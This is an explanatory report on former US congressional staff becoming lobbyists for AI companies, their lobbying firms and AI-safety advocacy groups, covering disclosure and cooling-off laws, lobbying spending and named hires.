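# Movement of congressional staff to AI companies, lobbying firms and advocacy groups

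## How do congressional staff become AI lobbyists, and under what rules?

Congressional staff work for members of the US Congress in a member's own office (personal staff), for a committee (committee staff) or for a party leader. They advise members, negotiate bills and settle much of the wording. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), have hired former congressional staff to represent them in Washington. The lobbying firms these companies pay have also hired former staff, as have nonprofit groups that press for laws against severe risks from advanced AI.

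Americans call the movement of people between government jobs and jobs aimed at influencing government the "revolving door". It is legal and much older than the AI industry. One federal law requires lobbyists to disclose who they work for and what subjects they lobby on, and another bars some former staff from lobbying some of their old colleagues for a year.

### Who handles a bill

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff; most senators have larger offices. The chief of staff, often with a deputy, runs the office, hires people and gives the member political advice. The legislative director supervises the policy work. Legislative assistants work under the director and often cover several subjects each, so one person may handle technology along with telecoms, trade and transport. Committees employ their own lawyers, called counsel, who know one area of law in depth and work for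 either the chair or the senior member of the minority party.

An idea for a bill can come from the member, a constituent, a government agency or a lobbyist. The usual route from there runs like this:

- A legislative assistant studies the idea, talks to the people it would affect and writes a memo. The legislative director and chief of staff advise the member on whether to pursue it.
- The assistant sends instructions to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of drafting lawyers in each chamber, who turn them into statutory language.
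- The assistant recruits cosponsors from other offices, and the member introduces the bill.
- In committee, counsel plan hearings, bargain with the other party and often rewrite the text before the members vote on it at a session called a markup.
- Leadership staff help the party leaders decide whether the bill gets a floor vote, or travels inside something larger such as the annual defence bill.

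Most bills never leave committee. A lobbyist who wants to change a clause needs to know which staffer is working on the text that week, what that staffer worries about, and who can overrule them. Recent congressional staffers often already know this.

Two efforts made AI a regular subject for congressional staff. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran nine closed-door AI Insight Forums with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, at which company heads, researchers, unions and civil-rights groups briefed senators. The four published a policy roadmap in May 2024. House leaders of both parties appointed a 24-member task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, which issued 89 recommendations in December 2024. Neither effort produced a law, but through both, staff spent months on the subject and met the companies.

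### What lobbyists must disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact with lawmakers, their staff or senior executive officials, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A registered lobbyist is someone who meets those tests and is named in the filings. An in-house lobbyist works for the company or group itself, which files in its own name, while a lobbying firm files separately for each client. The first filing is due within 45 days. Since January 2025, a firm has been exempt from filing for a client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists has been exempt if its lobbying expenses are no more than $16,000 a quarter.

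After that, a report is due every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, is five pages long and consists mostly of empty boxes. It lists $890,000 in expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000 as the form requires, and three issue codes, for computers, copyright and science. Each code has a few words of description ("Artificial intelligence, copyright" is one complete entry), the chambers and agencies the company lobbied, and the names of the lobbyists, four in all. The report does not name the lawmakers or staffers they met or give the company's position on any bill.

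The "Covered Official Position" column on these forms is useful for tracking the revolving door because it lists the past government posts that a lobbyist must disclose. In Congress, practically any staff job counts, whatever the pay. Lobbyists must disclose posts they held in the twenty years before they first lobbied for the client. When the law firm Akin Gump registered to lobby for OpenAI, it filled in the column for three of its four lobbyists. One entry in Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) runs from a legal fellowship on a subcommittee in 2013 to the post of chief counsel to Schumer in 2022.

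In OpenAI's own report, the same column is blank for all four lobbyists, but some of them may still have worked in Congress. A registrant has to state a lobbyist's past posts only once, when it first lists that person for the client, and most filers leave the box empty after that. The information should therefore be in the first filing that names the lobbyist. This is the registration for the original team, and for anyone who joined later it is the first quarterly report that lists them, usually with a tick in a box marked "New". A blank in that first filing should mean that the lobbyist held no covered position in the past twenty years, though a filer can also forget to fill it in.

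Even a complete entry does not necessarily show a direct move from Congress to an AI company. For example, the summary of Anthropic's filings on Legilist, a database of lobbying disclosures, includes a lobbyist who did not move directly, and whose listed House committee post ended in 2012.

The filings also omit people who never contact an official themselves, which can include former staffers who only give advice. The AI defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its message, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

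### The cooling-off period

The second law is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. Subsection (e) sets a cooling-off period during which certain people who have left Congress may not lobby certain former colleagues. The period is two years for senators and one year for House members and senior staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*.

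Staff count as "senior" based on their pay, not their title. The ban applies to former employees who earned at least 75% of a member's salary for a total of 60 days or more during their last year in the job. Members have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, so the threshold is $130,500. Many chiefs of staff and committee staff directors earn more than that, while most legislative assistants earn far less.

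What the statute forbids is a communication or appearance, made for somebody else and with intent to influence, that seeks official action. Who is off limits depends on the old job:

- **House personal staff:** the former boss and everyone the former boss employs.
- **House committee staff:** the members and staff of that committee, plus anyone who sat on it in the year before the departure.
- **House leadership staff:** the chamber's leaders and their leadership staff.
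- **Senate staff of any kind:** every senator and every employee of the Senate.

The Senate rule is much broader because Congress extended it to the whole chamber in 2007 and left the House version unchanged. The House has no cooling-off period for staff paid below the threshold. Under Senate Rule 37, former aides at any pay level may not lobby their old office or committee for a year if they become registered lobbyists or go to work for an employer of lobbyists to influence legislation. Rule 37 is a chamber rule and carries no criminal penalties.

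Throughout the year, former House staff can still lobby the Senate, and former Senate staff can lobby the House. Subsection (e) does not cover contacts with the White House or federal agencies. Former staff may also advise an employer behind the scenes on whom to see, what to ask for and which arguments will fail, but a message that a colleague delivers in the former staffer's name counts as the former staffer's own contact. An exception is that senior staff may not advise foreign governments for a year in order to influence US officials.

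In a memorandum for departing members, the House Committee on Ethics (2022) also reminds current members and staff that they may not help anyone break these restrictions. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, staff senior enough to file financial disclosures must notify their ethics committee within three business days of starting job talks with a private employer, and must recuse themselves from matters where the talks create a conflict of interest.

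In a hypothetical case, a deputy chief of staff leaves a House member's office on 31 January and starts at an AI company on 9 February. The member has sponsored an AI bill that the company opposes.

If the salary was $140,000, the former staffer may not call, write to or meet their old boss, or anyone on the old boss's payroll, to ask for changes to the bill until the end of the following January. From the first day in the new job, however, they may call the bill's lead cosponsor, any other House member's office, the counsel of a committee that another member chairs, and all 100 Senate offices. They may also tell a colleague at the company exactly what would persuade the old boss, and write the briefing paper that the colleague takes to the meeting, as long as the paper is presented as the company's and the former staffer does not attend.

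If the staffer had instead earned $110,000, the cooling-off period would not apply, and they could lobby their former boss from 9 February.

If the same person had left a Senate office with a salary of $140,000, they could not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year, but they could lobby anyone in the House. With a salary of $110,000, they would be barred only from lobbying their old Senate office, and only under Rule 37.

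In each version, if the new hire meets the tests for contacts and time, the company should name them in its first-quarter report, due on 20 April, and list the deputy chief's post in the covered-position column. So a registration filed a few weeks after someone leaves Congress is not evidence of a breach. An outsider would need to know the person's pay and whom they contacted to judge whether there was one. Both chambers publish staff pay, but nobody has to publish a record of the contacts.

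### How much demand has grown

Lobbying budgets are a rough measure of how much companies want former congressional staff. The table shows what four companies reported in their filings; Google and Meta are included only for recent periods, for scale. OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin, a website that compiles company records, and Anthropic's come from Legilist. Most of the 2026 figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's 2025 total comes from Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

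| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26m (fourth quarter only) | no in-house report | – | – |
| 2024 | $1.76m | $0.72m | – | – |
| 2025 | $2.99m | $3.13m | – | $26.29m |
| First quarter 2026 | $1.0m | $1.56m | $2.9m | $7.1m |
| Second quarter 2026 | $1.2m | $1.97m | $3.57m | $5.99m |

Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It had also paid for some lobbying before it began filing its own reports. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts its 2023 spending at $210,000, presumably in fees to outside firms. Both companies still spend much less than Meta, which lobbies on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI.

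Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside firms reported, which the companies' own reports should already include, so its total may count some fees twice. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

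Some of this money pays for lobbying the executive branch. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists also contacted the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, while Commerce had export controls on the company's models. A former agency official may be more useful for that work than a former committee counsel.

Lobbying firms have done well too. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in 2025 earnings by outside firms from clients that mention AI, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, and said more than 100 organisations had hired lobbyists for the first time. These two quarterly figures are not comparable, because the counting method must have changed between them. A 36% rise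 implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025 on the newer count, which is more than the "record" at the end of that year on the older one. The 2025 totals also include a client's whole fee even where AI was one of several subjects, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the amount spent.

The number of lobbyists working on AI has also risen. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, up 168% since 2022 and equal to 26% of all registered federal lobbyists. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives both that number and 6,110, from the same research, without reconciling them, but only the lower number is consistent with the 26% share. Six of the biggest technology and AI companies, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, together had 307 lobbyists on all subjects in the first quarter of 2026, according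 to Fortune (2026), and 324 in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Alphabet's total rose from 88 to 111, while Meta's stayed at 86.

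## Whom did AI companies and their lobbying firms hire from Congress?

Since October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the lobbying firms they pay have named at least 20 former congressional staff as their lobbyists, ten in-house and ten at outside firms. Only one of the 20, Tony Samp, has a documented record of writing AI legislation in Congress. Most of the others ran a member's office, supervised its policy work or served as counsel on other subjects, such as trade.

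Few of the 20 moved straight from Congress to AI work. Eight have a recorded departure date, and only three of them left after the start of 2023. The other five left between 2012 and 2022, and most of those five held other jobs before they lobbied for an AI company.

The table covers the ten in-house lobbyists and two from outside firms. The dates for Anthropic's team come from Legilist and from the first-quarter report that Anthropic (2026) filed on 20 April. The jobs listed for OpenAI's own team come from Legis1, a website that covers Congress, and have no dates. A dash in the last column is weak evidence, because lobbying forms list job titles and not the subjects a person handled.

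| Lobbyist | Client | Last known post in Congress | Left Congress | First listed for the client | Documented AI work in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Samp | OpenAI, through DLA Piper | Senior policy adviser, Sen. Heinrich | By 2021 | Firm began October 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act; Senate AI Caucus |
| Reginald Babin | OpenAI, through Akin Gump | Chief counsel, Sen. Schumer | 2022 | 21 November 2023 | – |
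| Chan Park | OpenAI | General counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee | No date; later at Microsoft | Late 2023 | – |
| Matt Rimkunas | OpenAI | Deputy chief of staff, Sen. Graham | No date | By third quarter 2025 | – |
| Justin Oswald | OpenAI | Chief of staff, Rep. Meng | No date | By third quarter 2025 | – |
| Meghan Dorn | OpenAI | Senate Foreign Relations Committee, or Sen. Graham's office | No date | By third quarter 2025 | – |
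| Rachel Appleton | Anthropic | Counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee | 2021 | Reportedly March 2024 | – |
| Jared Powell | Anthropic | Chief of staff, Rep. Lee | April 2025 | Between April and December 2025 | – |
| Brian Peters | Anthropic | Legislative assistant, Rep. Inslee | No date | By end of 2025 | – |
| Anthony Cimino | Anthropic | House Financial Services Committee | February 2012 | First quarter 2026 | – |
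| Benjamin Merkel | Anthropic | Legislative director, Sen. Murray | February 2024 | First quarter 2026 | – |
| Justin Maturo | Anthropic | Deputy chief of staff, Rep. Tran | January 2026 | First quarter 2026 | – |

### OpenAI's own lobbyists

OpenAI began lobbying Congress in October 2023 with one in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, and one outside firm, DLA Piper. Park had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee but came to OpenAI from a job as Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs, according to Bloomberg Law.

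By the third quarter of 2025, Rimkunas, Oswald and Dorn had joined Park. Rimkunas had been deputy chief of staff to Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Oswald had been chief of staff to Grace Meng, a New York Democrat. Legis1 describes Dorn as a former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staffer, while MIT Technology Review reported that she had worked for Graham. Both may be right, since staff often move between a senator's office and a committee.

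If Dorn did work for Graham, two of the four lobbyists on OpenAI's team at the end of 2025 came from Graham's office. Graham sits on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright law. At a hearing the committee held in July 2025, senators of both parties criticised AI companies for training models on copyrighted works. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 lists only Dorn and Rimkunas under copyright as a separate subject. It lists all four lobbyists under computing, where the description also mentions copyright, so Park and Oswald may have worked on copyright too.

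In 2026, OpenAI recruited mostly from other companies. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newest in-house lobbyists came from Meta, TikTok and Google. Some of them may have worked in Congress earlier, as Park had before joining Microsoft. Ann O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January. She came from the law firm Jenner & Block and had been chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom, according to the firm's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*.

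Other hires have political connections that are easy to mistake for a congressional career. Dean Ball, who joined in June to lead a new policy team, was the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported, so his government work was in the White House. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, named three hires for state policy in September:

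- Jessica Schumer is Chuck Schumer's daughter. Her own government post was chief of staff at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and she came to OpenAI from Amazon.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs came from Meta and once worked for the speaker of the Georgia House, which is a state legislature.
- Thomas MacLellan came from the cybersecurity industry, with earlier experience at the National Governors Association.

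*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, also covers former executive-branch officials rather than congressional staff. It lists more than 100 senior people who went from the Biden administration to AI companies, their investors and their consultants. Some people on the list may also have worked in Congress.

### Anthropic's own lobbyists

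Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist was reportedly Rachel Appleton. She was legislative counsel to Derek Kilmer, a Democratic House member, in 2017 and 2018, then counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee until 2021, and then counsel at a federal department. Anthropic's lobbying registration took effect on 19 March 2024, and its 2026 reports no longer list her.

Four people joined the team before the end of 2025. Only two, Jared Powell and Brian Peters, have clear congressional backgrounds. Peters started in 2001 as a press assistant to Jay Inslee, then a Democratic House member. Mary Croghan's main listed posts were in the White House and the housing department during Trump's first term, and Leah Graham's were in the White House and the Commerce Department under George W. Bush.

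Powell moved more quickly. He was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, from January 2021 to May 2024, and then to a "Rep. Lee" until April 2025. This was almost certainly Laurel Lee of Florida, the only Republican among the several House members with that surname. She sat on the House AI task force, which published its recommendations seven months after Powell arrived. As chief of staff, he would have known about that work, though a legislative assistant would normally have done most of it.

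In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic added Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo. Cimino, who signs the company's lobbying reports, had left the House Financial Services Committee fourteen years earlier. Merkel had worked for Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, for twelve years, rising from staff assistant to legislative director. Murray chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee when he left in early 2024 to become President Biden's liaison to the Senate. His experience probably helps with the spending bills on Anthropic's list, which that quarter included defence appropriations and money for an Energy Department AI programme.

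Maturo made the most direct move of the 20. He interned in the House in 2007 and 2010, and later worked for a Representative Johnson and for Mark Takano, a California Democrat. He became Takano's legislative director in 2018 and left for the Defense Department in May 2024. He returned to the House in January 2025 as deputy chief of staff to Derek Tran, another California Democrat, and held that job until January 2026. Anthropic listed him as a lobbyist for the quarter that ended on 31 March, so the gap was less than three months. If his House salary was above the threshold for the cooling-off period, he is barred from lobbying Tran's office until January 2027, but he could lobby most of Congress immediately.

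In the same quarter, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. Axios named defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" as the most notable subjects in the company's report. Maturo had worked at the Pentagon, and Tran sits on the House Armed Services Committee. Maturo may therefore have been as valuable to Anthropic on defence as on AI.

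Anthropic's second-quarter report lists the same seven people and shows more clearly which issues each one covered. Each covered several, as general political staff are used to doing. All seven lobbied on computing, science and defence. Powell, Cimino and Graham also worked on health care, while Powell, Maturo and Cimino covered energy. Only Graham and Cimino appear under consumer safety, where the company listed two bills, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act. Five of the seven lobbied on employment.

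### The outside firms

OpenAI's choice of outside lobbying firms followed the change of power in Washington. Akin Gump's 2023 team for OpenAI had two former aides to Democrats, Babin and Edward Pagano, and one former aide to a Republican, Casey Higgins. Pagano had been chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy and then the Obama White House's liaison to the Senate. Higgins had handled trade policy for House Speaker Paul Ryan until January 2019.

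In January 2024, Hogan Lovells registered to lobby for OpenAI with a single lobbyist, Norm Coleman, a Republican senator until 2009. He was not a staffer, so he is not one of the 20.

OpenAI's contract with Miller Strategies, which belongs to the Republican fundraiser Jeffrey Miller, took effect six days after the November 2024 election. The firm's registration lists one former congressional staffer, Jonathan Hiler, who was Tom Cotton's legislative director in the House and Senate and later ran legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence. OpenAI had paid the firm $680,000 by the end of 2025, according to *Sam Altman*, the Revolving Door Project's profile of OpenAI's chief executive. Akin Gump had earned $640,000 from OpenAI over nearly twice as long.

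Anthropic hired two firms in late 2025, and every former congressional staffer on their registrations had worked for Republicans. At Fierce Government Relations, which started on 1 November, they were:

- **Jake Vreeburg**, policy director for the House Republican Conference and for Representative Elise Stefanik;
- **Kate Hull**, staff director of a Senate subcommittee on ageing;
- **Mike Chappell**, deputy chief of staff to Representative Chip Pickering.

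The firm's other three lobbyists had worked in the executive branch. The entries for two of them, Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick, are identical, which could be a copying error. The lawmakers' offices do not check these entries against employment records before publishing them, so even a first filing can be wrong.

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid followed on 17 December with David Peluso and Adam Hechavarria. Peluso, like Powell, had been chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers, so Anthropic now had two of her former chiefs of staff. Hechavarria had been legislative director to Todd Young, who helped to run the AI Insight Forums. His entry has no dates, so it does not show whether he was still with Young during the forums.

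### Tony Samp

Tony Samp is the clearest case of an AI specialist who became a lobbyist. He worked for Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, first in the House and then in the Senate. His biography on the website of his employer, DLA Piper (*Tony Samp*), describes him as the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI, and as Heinrich's principal author of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The firm wrote the biography to attract clients, but few former aides can cite a particular bill.

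The bill, introduced in 2019, proposed a national AI strategy and $2.2 billion for work at universities, national laboratories and companies. Its core provisions became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The biography describes them as "signed into law", but Congress passed the defence bill over President Trump's veto.

DLA Piper began lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023. The Hill had included Samp in its list of top lobbyists for 2021, so he had been out of the Senate for at least two years when the OpenAI work began. Any one-year ban on lobbying the Senate would have ended.

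ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills mentioned in DLA Piper's filings for OpenAI. One is the CREATE AI Act of 2023, a bill from Samp's former boss, Heinrich, that would give researchers access to computing power and data. OpenAI publicly endorsed it in July 2024. The other three bills dealt with accountability for AI systems, deceptive AI content in elections and risk management by federal agencies. The page lists two lobbyists for the whole engagement, Samp and Steven Phillips, but does not show which of them worked on which bill.

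DLA Piper represented the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety advocacy group, until 2023, and by October of that year it was working for OpenAI. In March, the institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The disclosure law does not stop a firm from switching clients like this, and knowledge of how Congress writes AI bills is useful to both kinds of client.

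### Reginald Babin

Babin was valuable to OpenAI more for the people he had worked for than for his knowledge of AI. He started in 2013 as a legal fellow on a Senate subcommittee that oversees government contracts, then worked for Cedric Richmond, a Louisiana Democrat in the House. He joined Chuck Schumer's staff as counsel in 2017 and was chief counsel from 2020 to 2022. Akin Gump's registration lists no AI work in any of these jobs.

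He began lobbying for OpenAI on 21 November 2023, after six of Schumer's nine Insight Forums had taken place. The remaining three, on 29 November and 6 December, covered transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security, all of which mattered to OpenAI.

The timing proves less than it seems to. Babin had left Schumer's office the year before, so he did not run the forums as a staffer. OpenAI did not need him to get an invitation, because Altman had attended the first forum in September. Babin could, however, offer knowledge of how Schumer's office made decisions and who had influence there. The filings do not record whether he contacted anyone in the office.

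The one-year cooling-off period probably did not restrict him either. The registration gives only the year he left, but unless he left in the last six weeks of 2022, he started work for OpenAI at least a year later.

### Google and Meta

Both companies had large Washington offices long before ChatGPT, so a former congressional aide they employ may not have been hired to work on AI. In 2019, for example, Google hired Mark Isakowitz, Senator Rob Portman's chief of staff, to run its Washington office.

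Issue One's headcounts do not separate new lobbyists from long-serving ones, or former congressional staff from everyone else, so counting hires since 2023 would require the first filing for each of the nearly 200 people who lobbied for the two companies in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's increase in lobbyists that quarter could be mostly people at outside firms.

Even a recent hire at Google or Meta may spend little time on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, both companies lobbied on children's online safety, copyright and chips as well as AI workforce training. Their clearest link to hiring at newer AI companies is that OpenAI recruits from them.

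### Few specialists, and a shifting party balance

One specialist among 20 may be an undercount, because job titles don't always show what someone worked on. A generous count would add Park and Appleton, who were counsel to the committee that handles copyright, and Powell and Hechavarria, whose bosses helped lead or took part in Congress's main AI efforts. That would still leave 15 with no visible connection to AI policy. AI companies have their own technical experts, and they seem to want former staff for their knowledge of particular offices and of how bills move.

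Of the ten in-house lobbyists, five had worked for Democrats and three for Republicans, if Dorn counts as a former Graham aide. The other two, Park and Cimino, held committee posts with no party attached. At the outside firms, by contrast, three had worked for Democrats and seven for Republicans.

Timing explains much of this. In 2023, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, three of the four former staffers at OpenAI's outside firms had worked for Democrats. All six on the registrations from November 2024 onwards had worked for Republicans. Anthropic's own hires in early 2026, Merkel and Maturo, had both worked for Democrats, though its new outside firms had supplied five former Republican aides only months earlier. Bills usually need votes from both parties to pass the Senate, which may be why Anthropic wanted people from both.

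## Whom did AI-safety advocacy groups hire from Congress?

Since 2023, AI-safety advocacy groups and the firms they pay have named at least 19 former congressional staff as lobbyists, almost as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and their firms. Like the companies' recruits, most of the 19 had run members' offices, supervised policy work or worked for committees. The filings don't record AI work in Congress for any of the 19.

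In a few cases, safety groups and AI companies used lobbyists from the same offices. Carrie Adams, who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, and Reginald Babin, who lobbies for OpenAI, both once worked for Chuck Schumer. David Peluso and Adam Hechavarria, who work at the same lobbying firm, appear in filings for Anthropic and for a safety group.

The count of 19 excludes the DLA Piper team that lobbied for the Future of Life Institute before the firm switched to lobbying for OpenAI. It also excludes anyone at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Encode, two other groups that lobby for AI safety laws.

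### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic House member, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. The group works on national security and present harms from AI as well as severe future risks. In late November 2026, ARI's *Team* page listed 36 people, six of them former congressional staff.

| Name | Job at ARI | Past posts in Congress |
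|---|---|---|
| Doug Calidas | Senior vice president, government affairs | Chief of staff, Sen. Klobuchar; chief counsel, Sen. Manchin |
| Mitch Kominsky | Vice president, government affairs | Technology policy counsel, Sen. Barrasso and the House Oversight Committee |
| Sarah Kessel | Director, government affairs | Professional staff, Senate Energy Committee |
| Chris MacKenzie | Vice president, communications | Communications director, Reps. Horn and Sewell |
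| Blair Mallin | Chief of staff | Director of operations, Sen. Klobuchar; scheduler, Rep. Israel |
| Aaron Dorshow | Policy analyst | Policy assistant, House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party |

The six exclude Carson, who was a member of Congress rather than a staffer. Kominsky is the only one of the six whose old job title referred to technology. Three now work in communications, operations or research, which need not involve lobbying.

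Several of the hires also worked elsewhere after Congress. Kominsky worked at the Transportation Department and founded a venture business, and MacKenzie came from Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies.

ARI's first lobbyists were Calidas and Satya Thallam. Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and a political appointee in the White House budget office under President Trump. Gastfriend announced in May 2024 that Thallam was joining ARI from the law firm Arnold & Porter (*Former OMB Senior Official Joins New AI Policy Advocacy Organization*, 2024). Thallam no longer appears on ARI's team page.

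ARI reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Both men lobbied on AI governance and on the spending bill that funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The bill mattered to ARI because the group had just led 90 organisations in asking Congress to fund NIST's budget request in full, according to Gastfriend's announcement. An aide who knows how appropriations work can help with a request like that without knowing much about AI.

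### The Future of Life Institute and the Thune–Klobuchar bill

The Future of Life Institute also hired a senior Senate aide, Jason Van Beek, who is its chief government affairs officer. According to the institute's page about him, he is a former general counsel to John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who now leads the Senate majority. The page does not give the year he left or the subjects he handled.

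In November 2023, Thune introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), which would have required transparency reports for AI systems that influence high-stakes decisions. Amy Klobuchar backed it. Thune's former counsel and Calidas, Klobuchar's former chief of staff, now lead lobbying for two safety groups, but there is no documented link between either man and the bill's text, and neither man's biography mentions the bill. Calidas's profile at the Federation of American Scientists dates his fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center from 2022, the year before the bill, but does not give the date he left Klobuchar's office.

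The institute's outside lobbyists at the law firm Dentons list less congressional experience. Of the four people in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, only Callie Fuselier lists a job in Congress, as a staff assistant to Senators Breaux and Reid.

### The AI Policy Network

The AI Policy Network focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and on the danger that humans will lose control of it. Jeffrey H. Starr, the network's chief operating officer, signed its first-quarter report on 20 April 2026, and the network is the registrant.

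The report names six lobbyists, five of them former congressional staff:

- **Clay White** was chief of staff and legislative director to Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and earlier worked for Jason Chaffetz.
- **Liam Anderson** was communications director to Stewart and to Mike Garcia, and also worked for Mike Gallagher.
- **Shaun Taylor** was deputy chief of staff to Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican.
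- **Ethan Saxon** was chief of staff to Mikie Sherrill, deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal and staff director of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee.
- **Carrie Adams** was communications director to Senator John Fetterman and also worked for Schumer, Nancy Pelosi and the House Rules Committee.

The sixth is Stewart himself, who served in the House until 2023. Half of the team therefore comes from one former House office.

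Stewart and White appear on the network's own report but work at Skyline Capitol, a lobbying firm that registered separately for the network. Mark Beall, who runs the network's government affairs, is not among the six. He came from the Pentagon, where he was the first AI policy director at its Joint AI Center, according to his profile at the Federation of American Scientists.

The report names 14 bills. Six concern export controls on advanced chips or the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Others would set up federal evaluation of advanced AI (the AI Risk Evaluation Act), protect employees who report dangers (the AI Whistleblower Protection Act) and support outside audits (the VET AI Act). Saxon used to work in the office of Blumenthal, who co-sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The filing doesn't say when he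 worked there or indicate that he worked on AI.

For the 2026 budget, the network also asked Congress to fund research on AI alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to keep them under control if they do not. It asked Congress both to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST office that tests AI models, and to establish it in law.

The report lists all six lobbyists under all four subject codes, so it does not show which of them handled chips and which handled the budget. In the second-quarter report, the network repeated both requests for 2027 and added the annual defence bills and the AI Incident Reporting Act. It also listed the House version of the CREATE AI Act. OpenAI had endorsed an earlier Senate version of that bill.

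The second-quarter team had one new lobbyist, Drew Ferguson, a Georgia Republican who left the House in January 2025. His one-year cooling-off period had ended by that quarter.

### ControlAI and the former Center for AI Policy

Smaller groups have mostly hired outside firms for their congressional experience. In 2024, ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, had two lobbyists who had once worked for House members, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI*. Jennifer Bell had been a legislative assistant to Thune when he was in the House, so that job ended by January 2003. Shawn Friesen had been legislative director to Mac Collins, a Georgia Republican who left the House in 2005. The bills listed for ControlAI dealt with deepfakes, not superintelligence.

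The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, used more senior outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists Mark Williams, chief of staff to two House Republicans; James Fitzella of the House Rules Committee; and Cristina Antelo, a former legal fellow with Senate Democrats. The in-house lobbyist listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* had no past government post. Thomas Larsen, one of the centre's founders, later went to the AI Policy Network to guide its legislative strategy.

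### Budgets and funders

ARI has by far the largest lobbying total of the three groups in the table. A Legis1 article on the group's lobbying in early 2026 put it at $2.81 million since April 2024, less than Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025 alone. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, lists smaller fees that the other two groups paid to individual firms.

| Group | Lobbying money disclosed | Known funders |
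|---|---|---|
| ARI | $2.81m from April 2024 to early 2026 | Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, individuals |
| Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 to Dentons, through March 2026 | Vitalik Buterin, among others |
| AI Policy Network | $130,000 to Skyline Capitol over four filings | Individual donors, mostly unnamed |

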